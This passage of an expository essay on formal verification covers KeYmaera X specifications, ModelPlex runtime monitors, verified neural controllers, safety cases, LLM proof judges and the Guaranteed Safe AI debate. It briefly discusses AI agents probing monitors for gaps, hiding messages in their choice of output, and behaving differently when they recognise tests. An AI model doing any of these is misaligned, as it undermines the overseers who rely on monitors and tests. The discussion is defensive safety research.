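The Navier-Stokes proof also raised doubts about whether the theorem was the right one. The official prize problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, offers several options, one of which allows an external force on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses a very specific force. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking about fluids without such a force, and that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told him: "The most important problem is unsolved." The official wording itself, not a translation of it, included an option that few experts cared about, and an AI that searches for any acceptable solution is likely to find such an option if it is easier.

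An engineer who only needs to know that the escalator is safe can ignore the written argument, since any valid proof of the right statement will do. The argument matters when people want to learn why the system is safe, reuse a lemma for another system, or rely on a part that nobody formalised. In these cases they should treat an AI's English explanation as unchecked, even when it accompanies a verified proof. For example, the predator-prey script that GPT-5 wrote for KeYmaera X contained a misleading comment.

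If people want the argument itself certified, the AI has to follow it step by step. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a study of proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, splits each proof into segments and formalises them separately, so that a reader can match every written step with a formal one. Researchers can also test whether a system follows the argument by giving it proofs with invalid steps. *LeanSide* (2026) describes this kind of test, in which a good system must not silently repair the invalid step.

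### Specifications of programs

A program's specification can go wrong in the same ways as a mathematical theorem. Suppose an AI specifies a sorting program by requiring only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Human experts make such mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite research on industrial verification in which specification errors made up a substantial share of the problems encountered during proofs. The team that verified the operating system seL4 had to revise its specifications many times before they matched the intended behaviour.

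A wrong specification is more dangerous as the main theorem than as an intermediate step. If the sorting specification were the main theorem, the proof would succeed even though the program could return an empty list. If it were only an intermediate step, the proof would get stuck at a later step that required a guarantee that no items had disappeared. By the rule above, intermediate specifications therefore belong to the proof, which is why those in the xv6 project needed less scrutiny than the main theorem.

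AI-written specifications of physical systems can be wrong too. For some of the kinematics exercises described earlier, none of the five translations was correct. An engineer with five different translations of a new braking system would have to decide which, if any, to trust.

### Catching a wrong statement

Several kinds of checks can catch wrong statements, and the escalator shows that they catch different ones:

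| Check | Test missing | B: test after the step | C: contradictory start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample search | can catch it | misses it | misses it |
| Emptiness check | misses it | misses it | catches it |
| Test cases for start and end states | catch it | miss it | catch it |
| Step-by-step simulation of the controller | catches it | catches it | catches it |

*Counterexample search* works only for false statements, so it stops being useful once a statement is proved. Repairs B and C are both true, so no search will refute them.

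*Emptiness checks* test whether anything can satisfy the assumptions. In KeYmaera X the starting conditions are usually formulas of real arithmetic, so quantifier elimination can in principle decide whether any state satisfies them. To find out whether a program α can run at all, one can check which states satisfy ⟨α⟩true. Someone has to check each branch separately. The escalator's loop body can always run, because the ride can last zero seconds, so a check of the whole body would miss a step-down branch with an impossible test.

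*Test cases* are examples whose answers people already know. For the sorting program, the specification should reject an empty output for the input 3, 1, 2. For the escalator, a person at height 2 should be able to step down to 1, which one can state and prove in dL:

```
x=2 ∧ v=1  →  ⟨ (?x>1; x:=x−1) ∪ x'=v ⟩ x=1
```

A useful set of test cases covers both what must be possible and what must be impossible. If it covers only the second, a controller that never does anything passes every test. But these test cases still miss repair B, because they cover only the beginning and end of a run. To catch it, somebody has to simulate the program one statement at a time and check the height after each, or notice while reading the program that its test comes too late.

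In *independent retranslation*, a second person or AI translates the same text without seeing the first version, and somebody compares the results. The comparison has to be part by part, because any two true statements are logically equivalent, and the prover can therefore easily show that repairs A and C are equivalent as whole formulas. Comparing their parts shows that the starting conditions differ, since x=2 and v=1 satisfies one set and not the other. Even a part-by-part comparison misses repair B if it considers only which states the programs can reach.

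A variant is to translate the formal version back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original text. Bastounis and colleagues object that the back-translation can be unfaithful too, so it needs its own check. Two translations by similar language models may also share a mistake, such as using natural numbers for the escalator's height.

Comparison works best when a trusted formal version already exists. *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026) describes an AI translation of 1,276 theorem statements from a textbook on program verification. The translation has about 60,000 lines of Lean, and 720,000 lines of Rocq prove that it matches the original. Nobody has to read the Lean version to trust it, because the prover has checked the comparison. An engineer could use the same method to move a system model from one prover to another, but not to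 check a formula against an English requirement, because a prover can't compare the two.

People increasingly use language models for that comparison. In *AIProver* (2026), the AI has to match each clause of the original theorem to the part of the formal statement that expresses it. Then it has to look for anything in the formal statement that is not in the original. This second check would expose the extra assumption v<0 in repair C.

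Such reviews find many errors but also raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems that included known errors and asked it about six types of error in each. It found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its alarms were justified. In an ordinary collection with fewer errors, that share would probably be lower. GPT-5.2 is an old model as of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. For now, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using language models to select statements for human experts, who make the final decision.

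Meta's experience supports this advice. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AIs had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then looked at the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 percent of the target statements, and could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error.

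Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate every text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution, sets r=1/(n+1), and remarks that (r+1)² = r²+2r+1. If the equation is a+b=n, then a=n, b=0 is always a solution, so no such n exists and the remark is meaningless. But in Lean, the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 by convention. A translation that uses this convention gets r=1, and the proof compiles. To be faithful in every such case, the AI would have to determine whether n exists, and no algorithm can do that for all equations, even with access to a solution of the halting problem.

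Like the undecidability of dL, this does not make any particular requirement hard to translate. A careful translator can also avoid the problem by adding the existence of n as a separate goal and leaving it open if nobody can prove it.

In a workable arrangement for KeYmaera X, the AI could suggest changes to the statement but not make them. For the unsafe escalator, it could report the run 2, 1, 0, −1 and propose the test ?x>1 before the step. The engineer would see the old and new versions side by side, along with the results of the emptiness check and the test cases. Once the engineer accepted the change, the software would lock the statement, and the AI could again try any proof.

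## From the proved model to the running system

Even when the formal statement is right, a dL proof covers only what the system model describes. If a valve leaks or a rail is icier than the equations assume, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) therefore adds a second kind of supervision, a runtime monitor that compares each control cycle with the system model. If they don't match, a simple fallback controller that people have already proved safe takes over.

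An older design called Simplex also switches from an experimental controller to a reliable one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ModelPlex goes further because the prover derives the monitor from the system model and proves it correct, and because the monitor checks the physics as well as the controller.

### Deriving the monitor

Mitsch and Platzer's example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. The controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds:

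```
repeat any number of times:
    f := ∗                    pick any real number as the flow
    ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m−x)/ε)       discard the run if the flow is out of range
    t := 0                    restart the clock
    x' = f,  t' = 1           let the level change for a while,
      & x≥0 ∧ t≤ε             at most ε seconds and never below empty
```

A negative flow drains the tank. The upper limit ensures the level rises by at most m−x before the next decision. The theorem is that a level starting between 0 and m stays there.

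The test comes after the assignment, as in repair B of the escalator. But here f is a command that has not yet reached the valves, so real software can still discard it.

An obvious monitor would check the claim 0≤x≤m, but it would raise the alarm only once the tank had overflowed. ModelPlex checks whether the system model could have produced the latest change. Let x be the level before a cycle, and let x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ be the values after it. If `tank` stands for the program above, the question is whether this formula is true of the measured values:

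```
⟨tank⟩ (x=x⁺ ∧ f=f⁺ ∧ t=t⁺)
```

A computer can't evaluate this quickly, because the program contains a loop, a free choice and a differential equation. The prover removes them with ordinary proof steps:

1. A single pass is one way to run a loop, so it is enough that one pass explains the change.
2. The chosen flow has to equal f⁺, so f⁺ replaces f.
3. The test becomes the condition −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m−x)/ε.
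4. The differential equation has the solution x+f⁺t⁺, which has to equal x⁺.
5. The level changes at a constant rate, so it is enough to check x≥0 at the beginning and end of the cycle.

What remains is plain arithmetic:

```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m−x)/ε   ∧   x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺   ∧   x≥0 ∧ x⁺≥0   ∧   0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
```

This is an open goal that nobody can prove, since it is false for many values. It would make an ordinary proof fail, but here it serves as the monitor. Each cycle, the software inserts the measurements, which completes the proof for that cycle alone. The slow quantifier elimination happens in advance, leaving only a few additions and comparisons for each cycle. KeYmaera X automatically derived the controller part of the monitor for four systems, including a robot and a cruise control, in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds each.

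### Cycles that pass and cycles that fail

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the controller runs every 2 seconds, and the level is 95. The highest permitted inflow is (100−95)/2 = 2.5 litres per second. The controller sets the inflow to 2, and two seconds later the sensor reads 99. Since 95+2·2=99, the cycle passes.

At 99 litres the limit drops to 0.5. If the controller chooses 2 again, which would raise the level to 103, the command fails the first part of the condition. Mitsch and Platzer call this part the controller monitor. It runs before the command reaches the valves, so the fallback can send f=−1 instead.

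Suppose the controller chooses 0.4 instead, which is allowed. The level should then be 99.8 after two seconds, but the sensor reads 99.9 because an extra 0.05 litres per second is leaking in. The full condition, called the model monitor, fails although the tank is still safe. The fallback drains the tank, and even with the leak the level is down to 98 two seconds later.

With a leak of 0.5 litres per second, the sensor would have read 100.8. The monitor would have been right, but too late. A third monitor, the prediction monitor, therefore checks whether a command leaves room for a disturbance of up to d:

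```
x + (f⁺ + d)·ε  ≤  m
```

At 99 litres with d=0.1, this allows an inflow of 0.4 but rejects 0.45, which could raise the level to 100.1 litres. With d=0.5 it would have allowed no inflow, and the larger leak would have done no harm.

### What the monitors guarantee

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the starting conditions held and the model monitor has passed in every cycle so far, the latest state satisfies the safety claim. If the prediction monitor has passed too, the system stays safe until the next cycle under any disturbance within the bound. Neither theorem requires anything of the controller's code.

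The bound d has to come from engineers who know the tank. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can deviate from the system model without limit. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes the timing problem in similar terms: the system could recover from a violation if the fallback stepped in when the violation began, but the monitor has to wait for a measurement that reveals it.

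Sensors are another weak point, because real readings would violate the exact equation x⁺=x+f⁺t⁺ in almost every cycle. The system model therefore has to include the expected error. If readings can be off by 0.5 litres, the controller must keep 0.5 litres in reserve, which halves the permitted inflow to 0.25 at a reading of 99.

Larger errors can go unnoticed. Suppose the sensor always reads 2 litres too low. The real level rises from 97 to 101 while the readings rise from 95 to 99, as the system model predicts. Every check passes, but the tank overflows. Comparing the sensor's readings with each other cannot expose the error, but a second sensor could.

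The monitor is itself a program and may contain mistakes. Mitsch and Platzer left open the step from formula to machine code. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) filled this gap by generating verified executable programs from the system model, and they tried these programs on ordinary robot hardware.

Fitting a proof to large existing software still takes a lot of manual work. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) does this for the path-following part of Autoware, an open-source driving system. A detailed system model with sines and cosines was too hard to prove, so Ishii proved a simpler one in which the car has to come within a set tolerance of a target point. A handwritten script then checked recordings of simulated drives against the proof's assumptions. Autoware reached its targets to within about 0.2 to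 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second. The script can measure how well the proof fits, but it cannot trigger a fallback because it runs after the drive.

### Controllers that learn

Because the monitors check commands rather than code, the controller can be learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), part of the project that the Future of Life Institute funded, used them to restrict a controller during reinforcement learning. As long as the last cycle fits the system model, the learner may choose only commands that pass the controller monitor. If the last cycle does not fit, the learner may try any command.

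That second rule departs from ModelPlex, which would switch to the fallback. Fulton and Platzer's reason is that the system model has just turned out to be wrong, so the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. For a small deviation, such as the leak of 0.05, the fallback seems the better choice. If the system model is badly wrong, neither approach guarantees safety.

They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controller from 12,848 starting situations in which a crash was avoidable. In half of the tests, the simulator shifted the car's position at random in 5 percent of cycles, a disturbance that the system model does not include.

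| Simulator | Training | Crashes | Falls behind | Keeps a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the system model | with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Fits the system model | without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random shifts | with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random shifts | without | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the system model was accurate and nearly every crash when it was slightly wrong. But in 96 percent of cases the car braked so much that it lost the car in front. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitors reduced such cases, although their table shows more than five times as many with them as without them. The controller was safe but worked poorly as a cruise control, probably because the learning method was so simple.

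Fulton and Platzer's method also suits neural networks, which often give a probability for each possible action. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains that the method can pick the most probable action that passes the monitor instead of going straight to a fallback.

### Proving the network safe in advance

Some systems have no good fallback, so it would be better to know beforehand that the network will never need one. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turn the controller monitor into a claim that the network's command passes it in every state that satisfies the loop invariant.

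Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a toy car whose position p has to stay positive. The controller sets the velocity v⁺ directly, at least once every T seconds. The invariant is p>0, and the claim about the network is

```
p>0   →   p + T·v⁺ > 0
```

If T is 2, a network that outputs v⁺=−0.4p satisfies the claim, because p−0.8p is positive, but one that outputs −0.6p violates it at every position. The claim concerns a single decision and contains no differential equation, because the dL proof already covers the motion. Together, the dL proof and the proof of this claim cover a drive of any length, while methods that simulate the network and physics together usually cover only a fixed time.

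Realistic monitors contain polynomials and many cases, which ordinary neural network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues approximate the polynomials with linear pieces, run an existing verifier on each piece, and check any counterexample against the exact formula. For an aircraft system, this took about 19,000 queries, whereas a simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

The aircraft system uses neural networks to advise pilots how to avoid a collision, with a different network depending on the previous advice. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them for the case where the other aircraft flies level. Two were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one counterexample, the system told the pilot to climb and then reversed its advice, and the aircraft nearly collided six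 seconds later. Even the two safe networks had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

In a second study, an airship controller performed very well on average, but unlikely gusts of wind made it provably unsafe in large parts of its range. Ordinary testing had not revealed this.

The aircraft networks, with 270 neurons each, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. Language models have billions of parameters, so proofs of this kind are far from feasible for them. A runtime monitor avoids this problem because it does not analyze the network's internals.

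Prebet and colleagues applied both approaches to highway driving in one lane. Their proof covers trips of any length, with varying reaction times and braking power. But the simulator used to train the networks did not match the written specification on which the proof was based. Prebet and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch and still found many unsafe decisions. A network can therefore learn to drive well in the simulator and still break the proof's assumptions.

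### Surroundings that are partly unknown

All these monitors require fairly exact equations. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement by proving safety for a family of system models and narrowing the family down during operation.

In one of their examples, a train's brakes don't respond exactly as commanded. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the actual acceleration is θu+φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses the worst-case values of θ and φ. Suppose full braking is u=−1 and engineers at first know only that θ is at least 0.5 and φ at most 0.1. The train will then slow by at least 0.4 metres per second every second, so at 20 metres per second it could need up to 20²/(2·0.4) = 500 metres to stop. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, that distance falls to about 235 metres, and the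 shield can let the train run faster for longer.

The measurements are noisy, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also depends on knowing the form of the equation and the spread of the noise. Feng and colleagues can also handle a track whose slope is an unknown function of position, but someone has to state how quickly the slope can change.

### Agents without agreed equations

A general-purpose AI agent that writes programs, sends emails and buys things has no system model like the tank's, but parts of its surroundings do follow exact rules. Suppose an agent has a budget of b dollars, has spent s, and proposes to pay p. A monitor that allows the payment only if s+p≤b guarantees that the agent stays within its budget, however large its neural network is. Afterwards the bank statement should show total spending of s+p. If it shows more, the system model omits a charge, just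 as the tank's model omitted the leak. Similar checks can cover access to files and networks.

The agent could still spend the money on something harmful. To rule that out, somebody would have to define harm in terms a monitor can measure. Even for simple robots, *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the need for handcrafted descriptions of the surroundings a major drawback of such methods. For an email, no equation predicts what the reader will do, so there is no expected x⁺ to compare with the outcome. A second AI could judge whether the email looks harmful, which may well be useful, but passing that check would not extend any theorem to the real world. Proposals for formal guarantees about general AI would have to supply the missing system model.

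Estimating the unknown parts during operation, as Feng and colleagues do, would not be enough, because their method assumes random noise with a known spread. The behavior of people responding to an agent does not fit that assumption, nor does the behavior of an agent that looks for gaps in its monitor.

Some rules are also unsuitable for any monitor. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) traces the field to Schneider's work on which safety policies a monitor can enforce. A monitor can use only what has happened so far, and it has to detect a violation before the action that completes it. It can do this for "Never spend more than b" but not for "Never mislead a customer", because it may take weeks to find out whether a message was misleading.

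A safe fallback is also harder to find for an agent than for a train, which can brake. Stopping an agent does not recall an email it has sent, and stopping it halfway through changing a database may leave the database unusable. However, a monitor for an agent often has more time than one for a vehicle. An email can be held for an hour until a person has read it, while a car at motorway speed travels 60 metres in two seconds.

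## Safety arguments that no kernel can check

Proof alone cannot show that an AI agent's emails are harmless. Engineers in older industries have the same problem with worn parts, bad weather and human error, so they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It contains test results and expert judgement, and may also contain proofs.

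### Which links a prover can check

Suppose the operators of the water tank want to argue that it will not overflow in the coming year. A very short safety case could look like this:

```
     Claim                                              Support
A.   If B, C and D are true, the tank won't overflow.   dL proof
B.   Leaks add at most 0.1 litres per second.           a month of measurements
C.   The sensor is off by at most 0.5 litres.           calibration
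D.   The drain opens whenever the fallback needs it.    1,000 tests, no failures

Therefore the tank won't overflow.
```

A prover can check A, and it can check that the conclusion follows from A, B, C and D. It can't check whether B, C and D are true, because they are about a real tank.

The evidence for D also doesn't prove it. A drain that failed in 0.3 percent of attempts would still pass 1,000 tests in a row about 5 percent of the time. The tests therefore make a higher failure rate unlikely, but they don't show that the drain always opens. If the fallback needs the drain ten times a year, a 0.3 percent failure rate gives about a 3 percent chance of at least one failure that year.

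A prover can check this arithmetic too, but the result of the arithmetic applies only if the tests resemble real use. If the engineers ran all 1,000 tests in summer, they learned nothing about a frozen valve. Somebody also has to decide whether a risk of 3 percent is acceptable.

The operators could write the whole case in Lean, with B, C and D as axioms. Lean's list of axioms would then help a reviewer see exactly what the case assumes. But Lean does not check whether axioms are true of the physical system, so it would accept these even if the drain had rusted shut.

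OpenAI is working towards safety cases for training its most advanced AI systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines on technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to deployment, including sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring and incident response.

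Most of this is closer to B, C and D than to A. For example, engineers can test whether an AI escapes its sandbox, but they have to judge whether the sandbox would also hold a more capable AI.

### AI systems as authors and reviewers

Language models can write safety cases and look for gaps in them. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), most of the systems that write them use OpenAI's GPT models and present each case as a diagram of claims, arguments and evidence. Some start from argument patterns that people have written as formal rules. Other systems look for defeaters, which are reasons why an argument might fail, such as the frozen valve. *LLMs as Judges* tries to automate the review of safety cases, which none of the systems it surveyed had done.

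Conventional review software mostly checks structure, such as whether every claim leads to some evidence, and the case for the tank would pass that check. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes language models as promising for finding a broader range of defeaters (objections to a safety argument), but says these methods have limited coverage and still rely on human judgement. The defeaters that an AI generates also need checking, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) tries to automate that step.

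Finding defeaters suits an unreliable AI in one respect, because a bad objection, much like a bad invariant, wastes some of an engineer's time but does no other harm. However, engineers can tell when an invariant is missing because the proof stays open, while nothing shows them that an objection is missing. If an AI lists 50 objections and the engineers answer them all, the safety case looks finished even if the AI missed others.

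### Judging proofs without running the prover

It is hard to measure how well an AI reviews safety cases, because nobody has a set of correct verdicts to compare its reviews against. Lean can check whether a formal proof is valid, and *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) used this to test how well language models recognise a valid proof just by reading it.

They wanted such judges for training. Lean rejects a proof that fails at the last step just as it rejects complete nonsense, so a model learns nothing from near misses. A judge that could recognise partial progress would give the model more to learn from.

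The test has 250 pairs of Lean proofs, each with one valid and one invalid proof of the same theorem. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote or edited the invalid ones, following five recipes. The simplest recipe makes a single small change:

```
given   h1 : a < b   and   h2 : b < c,   prove   a < c

valid:      lt_trans h1 h2
invalid:    lt_trans h2 h1
```

The lemma `lt_trans` needs the two facts in the right order, so Lean rejects the second version immediately. The other recipes add reassuring comments to a wrong proof, replace the proof with a Python program, imitate mistakes typical of language models, or produce a long, impressive proof that fails.

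Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and had to choose the valid proof both times. These are the percentages for two general language models and for Selene-1-70B, which its developers trained specifically as a judge:

| Invalid proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small change | 46 | 26 | 44 |
| Reassuring comments | 52 | 40 | 44 |
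| Python program | 72 | 38 | 96 |
| Typical mistakes | 50 | 46 | 18 |
| Long and impressive | 60 | 36 | 20 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 26 models, at 59.8 percent overall. (Its five scores in the table average 56, so the overall figure apparently leaves out some pairs.) When it graded each proof separately, it gave the valid one the higher grade in 70.1 percent of pairs.

Ulusan and colleagues conclude that most of the models do no better than chance, but this depends on how chance is defined. A judge that tosses a coin for each order is right in both orders for only 25 percent of pairs. Of the 26 models, 17 beat that, some of them barely, and only Claude Opus 4.5 scored above 50 percent.

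Models trained to write Lean proofs did worst, and none reached 25 percent. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B nearly always chose whichever proof came first, so it was right 94.9 percent of the time when the valid proof was first and 9.8 percent when it was second. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that such models learn from correct proofs and get little practice at spotting errors.

The order also affected Claude Opus 4.5, which was right 85.0 percent of the time when the valid proof came first and 69.7 percent when it came second. But comparing its answers in the two orders makes its errors easier to catch. It gave the same answer in both orders for 64.9 percent of all pairs and the correct answer in both for 59.8 percent, so about 92 percent of its consistent answers were correct, compared with only 77 percent for GPT-5.2. A user could accept Claude's consistent answers and send the other third of the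 pairs to a different reviewer.

The test was easier than ordinary review in one respect, because the judge always knew that exactly one of the two proofs was valid. A reviewer usually sees one argument and doesn't know whether it is sound. But both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may well score higher.

People can misjudge proofs too. Ulusan and colleagues give a few lines about n+0=n as an example of a long invalid proof, with a comment that the last tactic, `linarith`, cannot complete it. The comment is probably wrong, since `linarith` is designed for simple arithmetic of this kind and the two preceding facts already imply the goal. The scores should be unaffected, because Lean checked the actual test proofs.

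### Errors that the author and the judge share

A kernel can have bugs, but it applies the same fixed rules to every proof. A judge makes some mistakes even when it works as intended, and its answer can change with the order of the proofs or the comments in them. An author who keeps rewriting a bad argument may therefore get it accepted without fixing it.

The judge may also make the same mistakes as the author. Suppose an AI drafts 100 flawed safety arguments, checks its own work and discards 90 of them. An unrelated judge that also catches nine flaws in ten would find nine of the remaining ten. A copy of the author might find none, because the author already missed the flaws in those ten.

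FormalRewardBench does not measure this risk. Claude Opus 4.5 was both the best judge and the source of the invalid proofs, but it made most of the errors on request, and unintended errors are harder for the model that made them to recognise. Measuring the overlap would require collecting invalid proofs that a language model produced when asked for valid ones, then comparing how often that model and an unrelated one detect the errors.

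### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Another way to depend less on judges is to formalise more of the argument. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing this for AI in general. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
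- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The safety claims in KeYmaera X already have this form. In ψ → [α]φ, the hybrid program α is the world model, φ is the specification, and the prover is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow weaker guarantees than a proof that nothing bad can happen, such as an upper bound on the probability that something bad happens.

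They argue that testing alone is not enough for dangerous AI systems. A driverless car may have a good record until human drivers get used to it and start driving more aggressively around it. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Engineers brought the rate below 0.4 percent only once they understood the theory better.

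World models vary in trustworthiness. The lowest level is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels include causal models that human experts have fully audited and, above those, models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges, through handwritten rules for limited purposes, to a complete description of everything people might want. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to mix levels, for example with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker models of the people around it.

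People are too complex to predict exactly, so the world model can allow for everything they might do, as hybrid programs do for other drivers. But if it allows people to do too much, no useful action will be provably safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how uncertainty about the world model weakens a guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. For the water tank, with a step every two seconds and ε=0.0001, the bound falls to 37 percent after less than six hours. Keeping it at 99 percent for a year requires an ε below about 6 in 10 billion. The real tank would probably do much better, since a small error in the equations rarely causes an overflow. But no prover can supply ε, so people have to judge that premise too.

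### Is the world too complicated?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are unattainable in the near term. He gives the example of NASA's Perseverance rover, whose engineers formally verified properties of the landing software but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

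Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be reliable without being precise. It does not have to predict the exact temperature if it gives a correct upper limit of 50 degrees. The water tank proof uses the same idea, covering every leak of up to 0.1 litres per second without predicting any of them. This is a good answer to the objection that models are never exact, but somebody still has to find a bound that is true and tight enough to be useful.

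They disagree most clearly about viruses. Dickson considers whether one could prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. He thinks this would require simulating the whole human body over years, whereas in 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The starting data are missing too. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about a million times as much.

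Ammann proposes a narrower question, whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. Answering it would require modelling each viral protein with each protein on the cell surface, in a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein allows entry, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says it is still too hard for current technology.

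The narrower question makes the task far more realistic, and a theorem that a sequence cannot infect people would be useful. But it would not show that the sequence is harmless, because the sequence could, for example, encode a poison or, as Dickson mentions, be inserted directly into human cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious reply to the objection about complexity. They argue that an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker might try. And even if the AI has an accurate model of the world somewhere in its network, people may be unable to extract and check it.

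In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, objects that the proposal only moves the problem from showing that the AI is safe to showing that the world model is accurate. He would rather examine possible threats directly. He adds that even a small language model is far too large to verify. A verifier can avoid the size problem by checking the AI's individual outputs, as a runtime monitor does.

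Dalrymple and colleagues answer the main objection by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, but an explicit assumption can still be false. Formalising the water tank argument gave the operators a proof of A and a precise list of what else had to be true, but they still needed measurements and tests for B, C and D.

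An AI whose outputs are checked could still hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 control plans would pass the check, the choice can carry up to 10 bits. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which limits the message to one bit. This would work only for tasks that have a single correct answer, or that people can restate to have one.

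The two sides partly agree. Ammann does not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, or to work where much depends on individual behaviour. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support formally verified software. The two sides mainly disagree about physical systems between these extremes, and about whether AI will help to model them soon enough.

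Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would give major help with formal guarantees only once it was superintelligent, if at all. He already accepted that it would probably help with proofs, where progress has since been enormous. He doubted that it would help with world models and specifications, and there is much less evidence of progress on those. Language models can formalise many short physics exercises, but listing everything that could go wrong in a power grid is a very different task.

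### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

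In November 2025 the agency cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving quickly and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The money went instead to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

Ammann now directs the programme, which will end in late 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its critics always thought formal proofs would work in cybersecurity, although Ammann does not give their objections as the reason for the change. She still intends to move on to physical systems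 such as energy and transport.

Ammann also expects that, as AI takes over the proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. Part of the budget pays for software to help them, for instance by pointing out hidden assumptions and surprising cases.

The current call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* applies this to security software. Teams work in eight-week cycles, using AI to build components with machine-checked proofs, and state what the proofs assume and which attacks they cover. A separate team then attacks each finished component. If the attackers get in, they may have found a false assumption or a kind of attack that the proof left out. If they fail, the developers have the same kind of reason for confidence that 1,000 successful tests of a drain would give.

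## What human reviewers can check in very long proofs

When a tactic stops in KeYmaera X, somebody has to read the open goal and work out what is missing. This is realistic for the skydiver example, whose proof has only a few branches. But AI systems now write proofs so long that nobody will read them, and the people who rely on these proofs have to decide which parts they can leave the kernel to check.

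### Thirteen million lines

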